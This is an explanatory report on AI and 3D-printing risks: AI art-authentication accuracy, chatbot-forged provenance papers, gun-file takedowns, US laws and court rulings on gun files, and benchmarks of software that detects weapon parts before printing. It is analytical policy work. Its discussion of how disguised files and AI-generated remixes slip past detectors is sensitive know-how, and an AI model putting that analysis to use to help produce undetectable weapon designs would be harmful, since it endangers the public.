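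Somebody has to decide to carry out all of these steps. Scientific American's *This Treasured Fossil Turns Out to Be a Forgery* concerns a reptile fossil that had already been forged when scientists formally described it in 1959, and that was a prized specimen for decades.

### How accurate is AI authentication?

AI can also help the examiner, and companies already sell this as a service. Most methods use digital images, according to the survey of earlier work in *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). Such software analyses style and would not detect that a painting consists of printer ink.

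The best recent results are good but not decisive. Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) report in *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* that their system found up to 97.9% of true cases (its recall). When it was highly confident, it was right 95.8% of the time. They designed it to assist experts.

Results vary widely between artists. In *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026), researchers trained a separate program for each artist and tested it on that artist's drawings and on other people's. The published rates for four of the artists work out to the following counts:

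| Artist | Genuine drawings accepted, of 9 | Other artists' drawings accepted, of 81 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthonis van den Wijngaerde | 7 | 1 | 96.7% |
| John Constable | 6 | 2 | 94.4% |
| John William Waterhouse | 9 | 12 | 86.7% |
| Giovanni Francesco Barbieri | 6 | 19 | 75.6% |

A program that rejected every drawing would have been 90% accurate on this test, better than the programs for Waterhouse and Barbieri. Of the 25 drawings that the Barbieri program accepted, 19 were by someone else. The test was also easier than real authentication in one respect, because the other artists, unlike a forger, were not trying to imitate Barbieri.

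AI systems have given contradictory answers about the same painting. Researchers at the University of Bradford found a 95% resemblance between a disputed Madonna, the de Brécy Tondo, and Raphael's Sistine Madonna, and concluded that Raphael had painted both. Art Recognition, which sells AI authentication, reached the opposite conclusion. The company explains in *Raphael* that Bradford's system compared faces, whereas its own analyses features such as brushstrokes and colour. As a competitor, it has an interest in saying so, but the objection is good, since any careful copy of Raphael's Madonna should have a similar face.

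Art Recognition has its own critics. It rated most sections of one painting as authentic Rubens, but not the figure of the goddess Diana. Nils Büttner, who chairs the leading authority on Rubens, told The Art Newspaper that the painting's condition report made clear it was not an original. Such a report can contain physical evidence that a photograph lacks. The company also gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and KQ2 reports that conventional research, including studies of the artist's letters, later supported that result. A single case cannot show whether 97 out of 100 paintings given that score are genuine.

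Experts make mistakes too. Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, acclaimed a 1937 painting by the forger Han van Meegeren as a Vermeer. So when an expert and a program disagree, that is a reason to test the paint. These AI tests all used paintings or drawings, so their error rates are a poor guide to coins, fossils or statuettes.

### Provenance papers written by AI

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that fraudsters were using chatbots to forge invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity. Futurism's *For Art's Sake* quotes the newspaper's main source, Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurance firm Marsh. A loss adjuster, who assesses insurance claims, had received dozens of certificates for a collection of decorative paintings. The certificates looked convincing until a slip by the claimant raised suspicion (ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging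 Art Documentation*).

Some owners did not mean to deceive anyone but had believed references that an AI tool made up when they asked it about a work (ArtDependence, *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real*, 2025). An insurer or dealer who finds a false reference should not assume fraud.

These accounts all come from one newspaper report, so the evidence is limited to a broker's experience and a batch that an adjuster found suspicious. Insurers outside the art trade have made the same complaint. In October 2026, Australian insurers said their defences had not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

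People forged provenance long before chatbots existed. Eric Spoutz, a Michigan art dealer arrested in 2016, used a vintage typewriter, old paper and invented names to sell fake abstract paintings (Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime's *When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions* (2021)).

The clearest recent case also began without AI tools. Andrew Crowley tried to sell three supposedly ancient Greek figures and an Anatolian statuette through Sotheby's in London, with invoices dated 1976. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, reports that Sotheby's noticed inconsistencies and contacted the police in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investigators found that the invoices were made with printer technology that did not exist in the 1970s and a typeface that dated from 2001. Crowley pleaded guilty, and in May 2026 a judge sentenced him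 to two years in prison.

Expert evidence suggested that the figures were modern, but the conviction rested on the papers. The judge seems to have accepted that Crowley believed the figures were ancient. Court cases may make papers seem more important than they are, because a false date on an invoice is easier to prove than the age of a carved stone.

Even so, forged papers probably now matter more than printed objects. A chatbot can make a false history more fluent at almost no cost, while a printed object still has to pass inspection under a magnifying glass and a test of its material. Forged papers can also deceive people without a forged object. After a theft or a fire, the insurer may have only papers to examine. Looters can use forged papers to sell genuine antiquities, as happened with an Egyptian stone head that a dealer brought to an art fair in the Netherlands. Discover reports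 that specialists confirmed the head was authentic, and that investigators found the earlier sellers' ownership papers were fake.

Tests on the printing would have exposed Crowley's invoices even if they had been better written. Those tests need the original sheet, so a buyer who accepts a scan by email cannot use them. The buyer should also check the story against records that the seller does not control. The invoices named the buyer as John Crowley, but The Art Newspaper found nobody of that name registered at the address they gave. Checking one archive may not be enough for a valuable work, because John Drewe, who sold forged modern paintings in the 1980s and 1990s, tampered with the Tate's.

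## Removing weapon files from file-sharing sites

Many people who want to print something start by searching a site where others have posted designs, so a site can make printed weapons harder to obtain by refusing to host the files. This is the oldest of the controls. Removing files works only for weapons, because the file for a counterfeit or a forgery looks the same as the file for a legitimate copy.

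### Why Thingiverse tightened its checks

Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for free printable designs, had banned working firearms for years, but its checks had not kept up with its growth. ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* (2025) reported that investigators from the Manhattan district attorney's office and the New York police had found hundreds of designs for printed weapons on the site.

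The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, was already pressing printer manufacturers. In March 2025 he asked the Chinese company Creality to make its printers detect and block common gun parts, remove any gun blueprints from its cloud platform, and forbid making illegal weapons in its user agreement (Davenport, 2025, *Manhattan DA calls on 3D printing companies*). Bragg and two state legislators had also proposed in 2023 to make distributing the files a misdemeanor, according to a later New York State Senate bill memo. Thingiverse agreed to improve its moderation after talks with his office, and the change became public in July 2025.

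### From upload to removal

Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection* describes the system, which has four steps:

1. A user uploads a design.
2. An AI tool scans it and flags anything that looks like a weapon.
3. A member of staff looks at each flagged file and decides whether it is a working weapon part or a harmless object shaped like one.
4. If it is a weapon part, that person removes it. The software cannot remove anything itself.

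The third step matters because film props, airsoft models and toy blasters are allowed to stay. Software that classifies shapes often mistakes toys for guns, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested checks for image-to-3D services. Thingiverse uses different software, and the company gave Tom's Hardware no error rates, but a site that deleted every flagged file would probably remove many permitted toys.

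Reviewers can correct the software's false alarms, but they see the weapon files it misses only if somebody reports them. In a hypothetical case where the software flagged 87% of weapon files and reviewers removed 95% of those, the site would remove about 83% of weapon files this way.

Tom's Hardware mentions no appeal process for users whose files a reviewer removes by mistake. One would be easy to add, since a person already makes the decision. It would also let the company count its errors, and an assessor would want to see that count.

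Other large hosts had weaker written rules. Bragg told the printer maker Bambu Lab in July 2025 that its user agreement did not mention weapons, and his request to Creality implies that its agreement had no adequate ban either. A written rule gives a company grounds to remove a file or close an account, but enforcement matters more than wording. Thingiverse had a rule all along and still hosted hundreds of weapon designs.

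### What the removals achieved

The only published before-and-after measure comes from Bragg's office. Investigators found hundreds of weapon files on Thingiverse, and after the company improved its software, a test found that "a significant number" were no longer available, ABC News reported. The office was not a neutral judge, because it had asked for the change and was holding Thingiverse up as a model for other companies. The test suggests that the company removed files, but nobody gave a count for the second test, so the removal rate is unknown. It is also unknown how many harmless designs were removed or how many weapon files came back under new names.

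Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they searched three public sites and found objects similar to most of those on their restricted list. The list included keys and card-fraud parts as well as guns, so the search does not measure how well any one site moderates weapons.

Gun recoveries don't show an effect either. In August 2026, a year after Thingiverse's announcement, New York police said printed guns were still increasing. But they might have increased faster without the change, and people may print from files they downloaded long ago.

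### Removing a file from one site and from circulation

Bragg's office conceded to ABC News that moderation would not stop ghost guns from spreading. The office wanted to make the designs harder to find. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Leading 3D Printing Site Bans Firearm Files*, wrote that the change was unlikely to slow the spread of printed weapons because many other sites offer the designs.

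In one well-documented case, a publisher took its files down. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue a Texas company unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. According to Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company removed the files from its website by the end of the month, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November. It had already published them openly twice, and its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that millions of downloads followed. The company could not have recalled those copies even if it had stopped distributing the files altogether.

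Removing a gun file from one site affects only people who would have looked there and would not look further. Suppose 30% of those who want a gun file try a particular site first, and one in five of them gives up after finding nothing. Clearing that site would then cut the number of people with a design by 6%. Both shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The people who give up are likely to be the least determined, and may include some of the teenagers who appear in American police cases. Thingiverse is popular in schools, so even a small reduction there could be worthwhile.

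The more thoroughly sites remove weapon files, the more an AI design tool adds for someone who cannot draw. If removals halved the share of restricted objects with a similar file online, a perfect tool could multiply the supply of designs by at most about 2.3, up from 1.17. The success of removals would then depend partly on whether AI tools refuse to produce the same shapes, which they currently do unreliably.

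### Laws on distributing the files

A law can apply to every publisher a state is able to prosecute. The first test case was a law New Jersey passed in November 2018. The statute, which Krause quotes in full, makes it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or component. The ban covers distribution to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. Distributing includes selling, giving, lending, displaying and offering a file. The offence is a second-degree crime, the second most serious of the state's four grades.

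Because of the law, the Texas company screened its customers when it resumed online publication in 2020 and excluded people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. That is more than a single site could achieve through moderation, but it works only if the publisher has a known address and wants to avoid prosecution. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* points out that people can also email a blueprint, keep it on a flash drive or share it through encrypted platforms.

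Six states passed laws on printed or unserialised guns in the first half of 2026, according to States Newsroom, and they differ in how they treat files:

| State | Files | Guns and printers |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Unlicensed people may not possess digital instructions for printing firearms | Unlicensed printing was already a crime |
| Washington | Restricts distribution of gun-making code; federally licensed manufacturers are exempt | Bans unlawful manufacture with 3D printers or computer-controlled mills |
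| Colorado | Sponsors dropped a ban on distribution | Bans printing guns, large magazines and rapid-fire devices |
| Maine | No file rule reported | Requires serial numbers on privately made guns |
| Virginia | No file rule reported | Bans making, selling or possessing unserialised guns |
| New York | No file rule reported | Will require blocking technology in printers if a state working group finds it feasible |

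The details of Washington's exemption come from The Seattle Medium. A Minnesota bill that would have banned distributing the files failed in May.

Colorado's proposed ban on distribution was the mildest of these file rules. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Colorado General Assembly, made violations only a civil infraction. But Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat like the sponsors, would not sign the bill with that clause, the Craig Daily Press reported in *To avoid governor's veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision*. The rest of the law took effect on 1 July.

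New Jersey's new possession rule goes furthest. Police who find a printer and gun files in a teenager's bedroom can now act before there is a gun. The rule also applies to someone who downloaded a file out of curiosity years ago and never printed it. Hobbyists in Washington raised a similar worry while their bill was still before the legislature. FOX 13 Seattle's *3D printing enthusiasts worry over broad language in WA 'ghost gun' bill* reported critics' fears that the bill could make possessing code a crime and restrict props and models.

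On 6 February 2026, California and the city of San Francisco used existing law to sue a group of websites and people for distributing gun files. They allege that the defendants broke state limits on distributing firearm code, aided the illegal manufacture of guns and engaged in unfair business practices, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026). One defendant, a Florida company, countersued within a week. It argued that its guides, photographs and design files are expressive works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

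### Is code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It limits state laws on gun files but does not bind a private site such as Thingiverse, which can refuse any file. The argument against those laws has three premises: code is speech, gun files do more than operate a machine, and the laws restrict more than they need to.

Judges separate two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the First Amendment covers the material at all. If it does, the government has to justify its restriction, and it may succeed. Four federal appeals courts have considered whether the First Amendment covers code:

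| Court | Code in dispute | Covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, 1999 | A professor's encryption program | Yes, because specialists use such code to exchange ideas | The court later withdrew the opinion |
| Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Another professor's encryption program | Yes, for all source code | Returned to the lower court to decide whether the restriction was justified |
| Second Circuit, 2001 | Software for unlocking DVDs | Yes, where it conveys information to a person | Restriction upheld because it targeted what the code does |
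| Third Circuit, 2026 | The Texas company's gun files | Only if the publisher shows an expressive use | Case dismissed |

The Sixth Circuit compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a musical score, which is a means of expression even though most people can't read it. Krause, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, rejected the comparison because code can carry out a task with no audience, while a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed a counterexample from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

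Four courts have agreed that code can be speech, but in the Third Circuit a publisher has to show that its particular code is being used to express something.

### Are gun files mainly functional?

Krause listed five things for a court to examine: the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the purpose of the communication, and what the code communicates. The company failed at this stage because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what each one does. The lower court had offered the company a chance to add those details, but it declined.

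The company's best reply is that its files "do not self-execute". Blackman and Flores argue that the files are closer to blueprints than to a machine, because a person still needs other software, a printer, materials and judgement to make anything. They are right that the files are not enough on their own. As with the shelf bracket, a mesh contains neither the plastic nor the printing settings. But needing a skilled user does not stop the files from being a tool. Krause compared them to aeronautical charts, which other judges have treated as technical products more like a compass than a book.

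Whether a file counts as speech probably depends on the type of file. A person can learn little from reading G-code, but an engineer can study an editable CAD drawing. A text file on firearms law is plainly speech, and Krause noted that New Jersey's statute does not cover such files.

Blackman and Flores also object to the order of the questions. They would have courts treat any code that communicates something as covered, and consider what the code does only when judging the government's reasons. This puts the burden on the state, whereas under Krause's order a publisher must prove expression before the state has to explain anything. The order matters a great deal to whoever writes the complaint, but it may matter less to the final result, since the Second Circuit treated the DVD software as speech and still upheld the restriction.

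### Is the restriction narrow?

No appeals court has decided how the First Amendment applies to gun files. If it covers them, a court would most likely ask whether the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, as the Second and Sixth Circuits did for other code. If the court decided that a state was suppressing a message the state disliked, it would apply a much stricter test.

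New Jersey can argue that its distribution law exempts licensed manufacturers, applies only to recipients in the state and covers only digital models that can program a printer to make gun parts. Krause accepted the last point when she rejected the company's separate claim that the law was too vague. The company had argued that a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. She answered that the test is what the file can do, regardless of the user's skill.

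The company can argue that the law defines "distribute" broadly, since the term covers displaying a file free of charge to someone who only wants to look at it. Its lawyers also say the law was aimed at the company, and they quote the attorney general, who named its founder at the signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you". The state would also have to show that the restriction does some good when so many copies are already in circulation, and the published evidence on removals would not help it much. The possession rule would be harder to defend than the distribution law, because someone who keeps a file to himself doesn't supply it to anyone.

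### What the courts have settled

The Third Circuit's ruling of 12 February 2026 left New Jersey's distribution law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in the case, called the decision groundbreaking. *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), from the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group that sued alongside the company, attributes the ruling to legal technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. The foundation is right that the court never weighed the law against the First Amendment. But the requirement to prove expression first is a substantial new obstacle that a better complaint might not overcome. The court also dismissed a claim under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, because none of the challengers said the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

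Blackman and Flores acknowledge that on 27 February a federal judge in Florida called the Third Circuit's approach persuasive and denied temporary relief to the company that had countersued over California's case. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear its own case.

The company then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey initially declined to respond, but the Court requested a response in September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The request shows some interest at the Court, which can still decline the case. The petition also raises a years-long dispute between courts in Texas and New Jersey over where the lawsuit belongs, so the justices could take the case and send it back to Texas without deciding whether gun files are speech.

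## Testing software that recognises weapon parts before printing

Removing a gun file from a website does not remove the copies that people already have. Lawmakers in several US states therefore want software to check each design just before it prints and refuse forbidden ones. This requires a detection algorithm, which decides whether a design file matches a forbidden kind of object. Researchers have shown that software on a laptop can recognise disguised copies of known weapon parts in about a tenth of a second. It is much less clear whether the same software would catch a new design, or how many harmless prints it would block.

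### Four ways to compare shapes

*An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, an undated public code repository from Columbia University, compares four detectors. As a harmless example, suppose a law banned the L-shaped shelf bracket and a detector had to find copies of it among ordinary print jobs.

A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte in a file. The detector calculates the hash of each new file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known bracket files. Different files almost never share a hash, so false alarms are practically impossible. But any edit to a file changes its hash, even one that leaves the bracket's shape unchanged, so this method finds only exact copies.

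**Geometric signature.** The overtones of a bell depend on its shape, and a computer can work out an equivalent set of tones for any surface, including one that would never ring. It does this by solving the Laplace–Beltrami equation:

Δφ = −λφ

Here φ is a pattern of vibration that gives how far each point on the surface moves in or out. The operation Δ compares each value with the average of the values just around it. The shape's natural vibrations are the patterns for which the result is the same pattern multiplied by a constant, −λ. Each λ is proportional to the square of a vibration's frequency, and the list of λ values from the smallest up is the shape's spectrum.

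The spectrum of a perfect ball of radius R is 0, then 2/R² three times, then 6/R² five times, and so on. With a radius of 10 mm, the values are 0, 0.02 and 0.06 per square millimetre. There is no such formula for a bracket, so the computer represents φ by its values at the corners of the mesh's triangles. This turns the equation into a large matrix problem, which the computer solves for the smallest values of λ.

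Δ depends only on distances measured along the surface. Turning the bracket over or moving it does not change those distances, so the spectrum stays the same. Re-meshing covers the same surface with a different set of triangles, which changes the calculated values only slightly if the triangles are small enough. Size affects the spectrum, but the software can cancel this effect by multiplying each λ by the surface area. Doubling the ball's radius divides every λ by four and multiplies the area by four, so the products for the first two values above zero stay at about 25 and 75.

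Columbia's detector stores the spectrum of each known bracket and flags a new file if its spectrum is close enough to a stored one. A mesh file can hold several unconnected pieces, which Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues (2026) call shells in *SAMS*, a paper on checking meshes for tampering. The detector compares each piece with the stored spectra separately.

The method is about 20 years old. *An AI Approach for Learning the Spectrum of the Laplace-Beltrami Operator* (2025) cites a 2006 paper by Reuter, Wolter and Peinecke that called these spectra "shape-DNA". Spectra are somewhat less distinctive than that name suggests, because two different shapes can have nearly the same one. Bending a thin strip of metal into an L hardly changes distances along its surface, so the flat strip and the L have almost the same spectrum, even though only the L works as a shelf bracket.

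The PointNet detector samples points on the model's surface and passes the coordinates of each one through the same small neural network. In the version that Liu and colleagues built to check AI-generated shapes, the network turned each of 4,096 points into 1,024 numbers. Each number measures how strongly a point matches a feature the network learned in training, which might be something like closeness to an inside corner. The software keeps the highest value of each feature across all the points, so their order does not matter, and a second network turns those values into a score. Columbia trained its version to ignore which way up the object is.

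**Neural network on rendered views.** The software renders the 3D model from many camera angles, runs the images through the kind of network used to classify ordinary photographs, and combines the results into one decision. Of the four methods, this is the closest to how a person would recognise a bracket, so it is likely to confuse objects that look alike from the outside.

### The Columbia benchmark

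The benchmark started with 28 forbidden designs, all for conversion devices that fit one common make of pistol. Columbia researchers then altered these designs as someone might to hide the files while keeping them printable, for example by turning the part or re-meshing it. This brought the total to about 9,200 forbidden shapes, or roughly 330 per design. The benchmark also includes 4,400 harmless shapes, a mixture of scanned everyday objects and mechanical parts.

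Columbia held back 1,000 of the harmless shapes and about 4,000 of the forbidden ones for testing, and the detectors learned from the rest.

| Detector | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | 0.50 | 1 ms |
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Neural network on surface points | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| Neural network on rendered views | 0.9989 | 119 ms |

The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen forbidden file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The hash did no better than guessing because the altered copies no longer matched its list. The geometric signature's unrounded AUC was 0.99999809. The test files form about 4 million pairs of one forbidden and one harmless shape, so the signature ranked only about eight pairs in the wrong order. It flagged none of the 1,000 harmless shapes and missed two of the forbidden ones. None of the simulated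 disguises brought the signature or either neural network below roughly 99%.

A detector with an AUC just under 1 can still have a serious problem. If it ranks 0.6% of harmless files above every forbidden one and gets everything else right, its AUC is 0.994, but it can't catch all the forbidden files without also flagging 6,000 harmless ones in every million. A second detector that ranks 0.6% of the forbidden files below every harmless one would have the same AUC, yet it could run with no false alarms if its users accepted missing six forbidden files in a thousand. Columbia published false alarms and misses for the geometric signature but only AUCs and timings for the neural networks, so an assessor can't tell which of these cases the networks resemble.

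The benchmark results address some criticisms of this kind of software. Michael Weinberg, who formerly oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, wrote in a blog post on screening printers for gun parts (Weinberg, 2026) that software able to tell a gun part from a hinge did not exist, that such analysis would need a lot of computing power, and that matching files against a list of known parts was extremely fragile. The Columbia team ran the whole benchmark on one MacBook Air, which took 107 ms per file and could check a million files in about 30 hours at that speed. The software still recognised a known part after it was re-meshed.

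Weinberg's point about computing power is stronger when the check runs on the printer itself. Columbia assumed that the detector has the complete 3D model, as a slicer does, and calls the slicer the easiest place to check. A printer usually receives only G-code, so the software would have to rebuild the shape from that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes compulsory blocking, gives the example of a simple rectangular part whose G-code ran to 173,490 lines. It argues that the computers inside many printers could not rebuild the shape.

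An ordinary computer can recognise weapon parts before they are printed. In an early experiment, *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) turned G-code into flat outlines of the object seen from three directions. A neural network then sorted the outlines into ten classes, including pistols, toy guns and cups, with an accuracy of up to 93.6%. This figure probably understates how well the software would block weapons, because mistaking a revolver for a pistol counted as an error, although a printer should refuse both.

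They also tried the harder task of recognising an object from simulated camera pictures while it was still printing. The best accuracy they reported was 78.4%, reached when the print was on average about two-thirds finished. When the software classified objects much earlier, accuracy fell to between 12% and 15%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

### What no false alarms in 1,000 files proves

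A detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless files may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 files, a clean result therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Lower rates remain plausible, since a detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 on average would still have a 37% chance of flagging none of them.

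Columbia says a detector in real use should wrongly flag fewer than 0.01% of harmless files, or one in 10,000. By the same rule, confirming this would take a test on 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. The test is also too small to confirm that the detector meets the target for misses, which is under 0.1% of forbidden files. It missed two of 4,000, or 0.05%, but the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16%.

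Columbia acknowledges this gap and says that guaranteeing its targets would take datasets 10 to 100 times larger. It says it already has the data and lacks only computing power, because the team kept the weapon files on a personal laptop instead of copying them to a shared server. Harmless test files are also plentiful. *An AI Approach for Learning the Spectrum of the Laplace-Beltrami Operator* comes with 32,841 mechanical parts that anyone can download. If a detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate would be about 0.009%, just inside the target.

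The rule of three also assumes that the test files resemble what people really print. A mixture of scanned household objects and machine parts is a reasonable start, but people also print toy blasters, film props, small hooks and clips, and legal gun accessories. A detector is most likely to mistake these for weapon parts, so a test set with few of them will make false alarms seem rarer than they are.

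### The test used the same 28 designs

Columbia did not train its neural networks on the 4,000 forbidden test shapes, but it did train them on other altered copies of the same 28 designs. The geometric signature method could compare each shape with the spectra of the known devices. The test therefore measures how well a detector recognises a known part after someone has disguised the file. It gives no evidence about designs outside those 28, and Columbia says that a design missing from the catalogue will go undetected.

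Li and colleagues' figure of 93.6% has the same weakness. All 62,200 of their pictures came from 22 models, turned to many angles. They divided the pictures at random into 51,840 for training and 10,360 for testing, so the network had already been trained on other views of each test object. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping team, reported an accuracy of 98.16% on 61,340 small pictures that also came from 3D models. High scores on tests like these do not show how well the software would recognise a newly designed gun.

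A better test would leave out whole designs. The team could train a detector on 27 conversion devices, test it on the 28th, and repeat this until each design had been left out once. Even if the detector caught all 28, it could still miss about 10% of new designs, because 28 is a small sample. Making more altered copies would not reduce this uncertainty, since a thousand versions of one part still come from one design.

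Columbia sees no reason why its methods would work differently on other regulated parts. That may be too optimistic, because a conversion device is small and has to fit a particular pistol, which limits how much its shape can vary. Frames and receivers come in far more versions, and some other gun parts are little more than tubes. A detector would need to store many more shapes to cover them all, and each added shape is another that a harmless file might resemble.

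### Harmless objects that look like weapons

The most useful test with lookalikes, by Liu and colleagues, used 200 harmless lookalikes, 800 ordinary objects and 500 AI-generated shapes that had kept the features of a harmful object especially well. The detector with the best overall accuracy correctly cleared only 67.3% of the lookalikes and wrongly flagged the rest. A simpler method correctly cleared 87.6%. It picks 1,024 random points on an object's surface, measures the distance between every pair, and compares how common short and long distances are.

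PointNet, which scored 0.9938 in Columbia's test, did about as well overall as the simpler methods. This supports Columbia's finding that an old geometric technique can match a neural network, and suggests that much of the difference between the two studies comes from which harmless files they used.

The detectors also had different tasks. Columbia's detector only had to recognise 28 specific devices, while those of Liu and colleagues had to recognise a broad range of harmful shapes, including new ones generated by an AI model. A detector that looks for close matches to a short list should rarely flag a toy gun, but it will also miss most weapons. One that flags anything resembling a weapon will catch more weapons but also block more toys.

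Suppose 1% of print jobs are lookalikes. A million jobs would include 10,000 lookalikes, and the simpler method would wrongly flag about 1,240. Even if it wrongly flagged nothing else, its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.12%, twelve times Columbia's target.

### Why most flags could be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare weapon parts are among print jobs. Suppose a million jobs include ten forbidden ones, and the detector catches all ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. With a rate of 0.3%, the highest consistent with Columbia's test, it would flag about 3,000 harmless jobs, and only 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

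Ten in a million is an assumption, and nobody seems to have published the real figure. The table shows how the answer changes as the assumed figure varies, still assuming the detector catches everything.

| Forbidden jobs per million | Flags that are right, at 0.01% false positives | Flags that are right, at 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 3% |
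| 1,000 | 91% | 25% |

Ten forbidden jobs per million may be too low. If three million American printers each ran one job a week, they would run 156 million jobs a year, and 1,560 would be forbidden at that rate. American police probably recovered at least 1,800 printed guns in 2023, plus an unknown number of printed conversion devices, and they find only some of what people make. But one job can produce several parts, which lowers the number of jobs. Even at 100 forbidden jobs per million, most flags would be wrong unless the detector came close to Columbia's target.

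The harm from a wrong flag depends on whether a person reviews it or the printer simply refuses the job. On Thingiverse, software flags uploads and a person decides, so a wrong flag takes up a moderator's time. With 156 million jobs a year and 0.3% of them wrongly flagged, there would be about 468,000 wrong flags to review. At two minutes each, that would take about nine full-time staff, which a large company could afford. The wrongly flagged customers would be affected more, since they would have to wait for an answer and let a stranger see their designs. If the printer simply refused the job, they could not print the design at all.

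Wrong flags would also be spread unevenly among users. A detector that mistakes a particular hook for a weapon part will make the same mistake every time, so a workshop that prints the hook 500 times will get 500 refusals while most users get none. A company could fix much of this by adding the hash of each cleared file to an approved list. Exact matching works well here because the workshop has no reason to disguise its hook.

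### New designs and AI-made variety

A catalogue has to keep up with the designs in circulation. Veilleux-Lepage (2024), in *Blocking the Blueprint*, cites a study that found more than 2,100 plans for printed firearms between 2021 and 2023. Many were "remixes", or modified versions of existing designs. *LEOPARD dataset*, a project that makes artificial pictures of printed gun parts for training security scanners, puts the number of weapon designs freely available online at over 20,000. Neither figure is a count of conversion devices, so they are not directly comparable with Columbia's 28, but they suggest that a full catalogue would take a lot of work to build and need continual updating.

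Software that recognises weapon parts is usually compared to the many photocopiers that will not copy banknotes. Photocopiers have an easier task, because central banks print a pattern of small coloured circles on the notes for them to detect. Veilleux-Lepage thinks a similar mark in design files is unlikely to work. Gun designers have no reason to include one, so the software has to recognise parts by their shape alone.

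Every catalogue detector except the hash needs a tolerance, which is how far a file can differ from a known part and still count as a match. A looser tolerance catches more remixes but also flags more harmless objects, such as hooks and pipes. If some remixes differ more from the catalogue than some harmless objects do, no tolerance can catch every remix without also flagging harmless objects.

AI design tools make weapon parts harder to recognise by making variations easier to produce. *DOJ Seeks 3D Printing Industry’s Help in Stopping Illicit Use*, an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, predicted that people would keep making new designs to avoid filters and that AI tools could quickly modify older ones. Modifying a gun design used to take CAD skills, so a few people made the remixes and everyone else downloaded them. Maintainers could keep a catalogue up to date by adding each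 popular remix. If every user can generate a slightly different shape, no single version becomes popular enough for anyone to add it. Image-to-3D models produce these variations even when nobody is trying to avoid a filter, because they infer a new shape from each photograph.

For now, design variation makes replicas harder to recognise than working parts. A replica gun can vary almost anywhere and still frighten someone, whereas a conversion device works only if certain surfaces are the right size and in the right place. The AI-generated device that Liu and colleagues measured had one dimension more than a quarter over its target. Because working parts need those surfaces, remixes of the same part should have more in common than their outlines suggest. Better text-to-CAD tools will make it easier to produce variations that fit, but working parts will still need those surfaces.

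Veilleux-Lepage recommends training software on features that firearm parts share instead of relying on a fixed list. This would probably catch some remixes that a list misses. However, the neural networks in Columbia's test had also learned from the 28 known designs, and Columbia does not expect them to recognise a truly new one.

### Judging what a part does

Columbia concludes that recognising new designs would require software that works out whether a shape could function as a device, not just whether it looks like one. Weinberg doubts that software can do this. He points out that even expensive engineering programs can calculate where a part will crack but can't determine whether a spring belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. A gun's safety switch can look much like a switch for a door.

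To judge a part's function, a program would need information that isn't in the file. For a conversion device, it would need accurate models of the pistols the device might fit. It would then have to find where the part fits, simulate the moving parts and check whether the gun would keep firing. It would also have to make assumptions about the plastic and about any filing or drilling after printing. If it assumed no filing or drilling, it would miss parts that need a little finishing, but if it assumed too much, it would flag many ordinary blocks of plastic as potential weapon parts.

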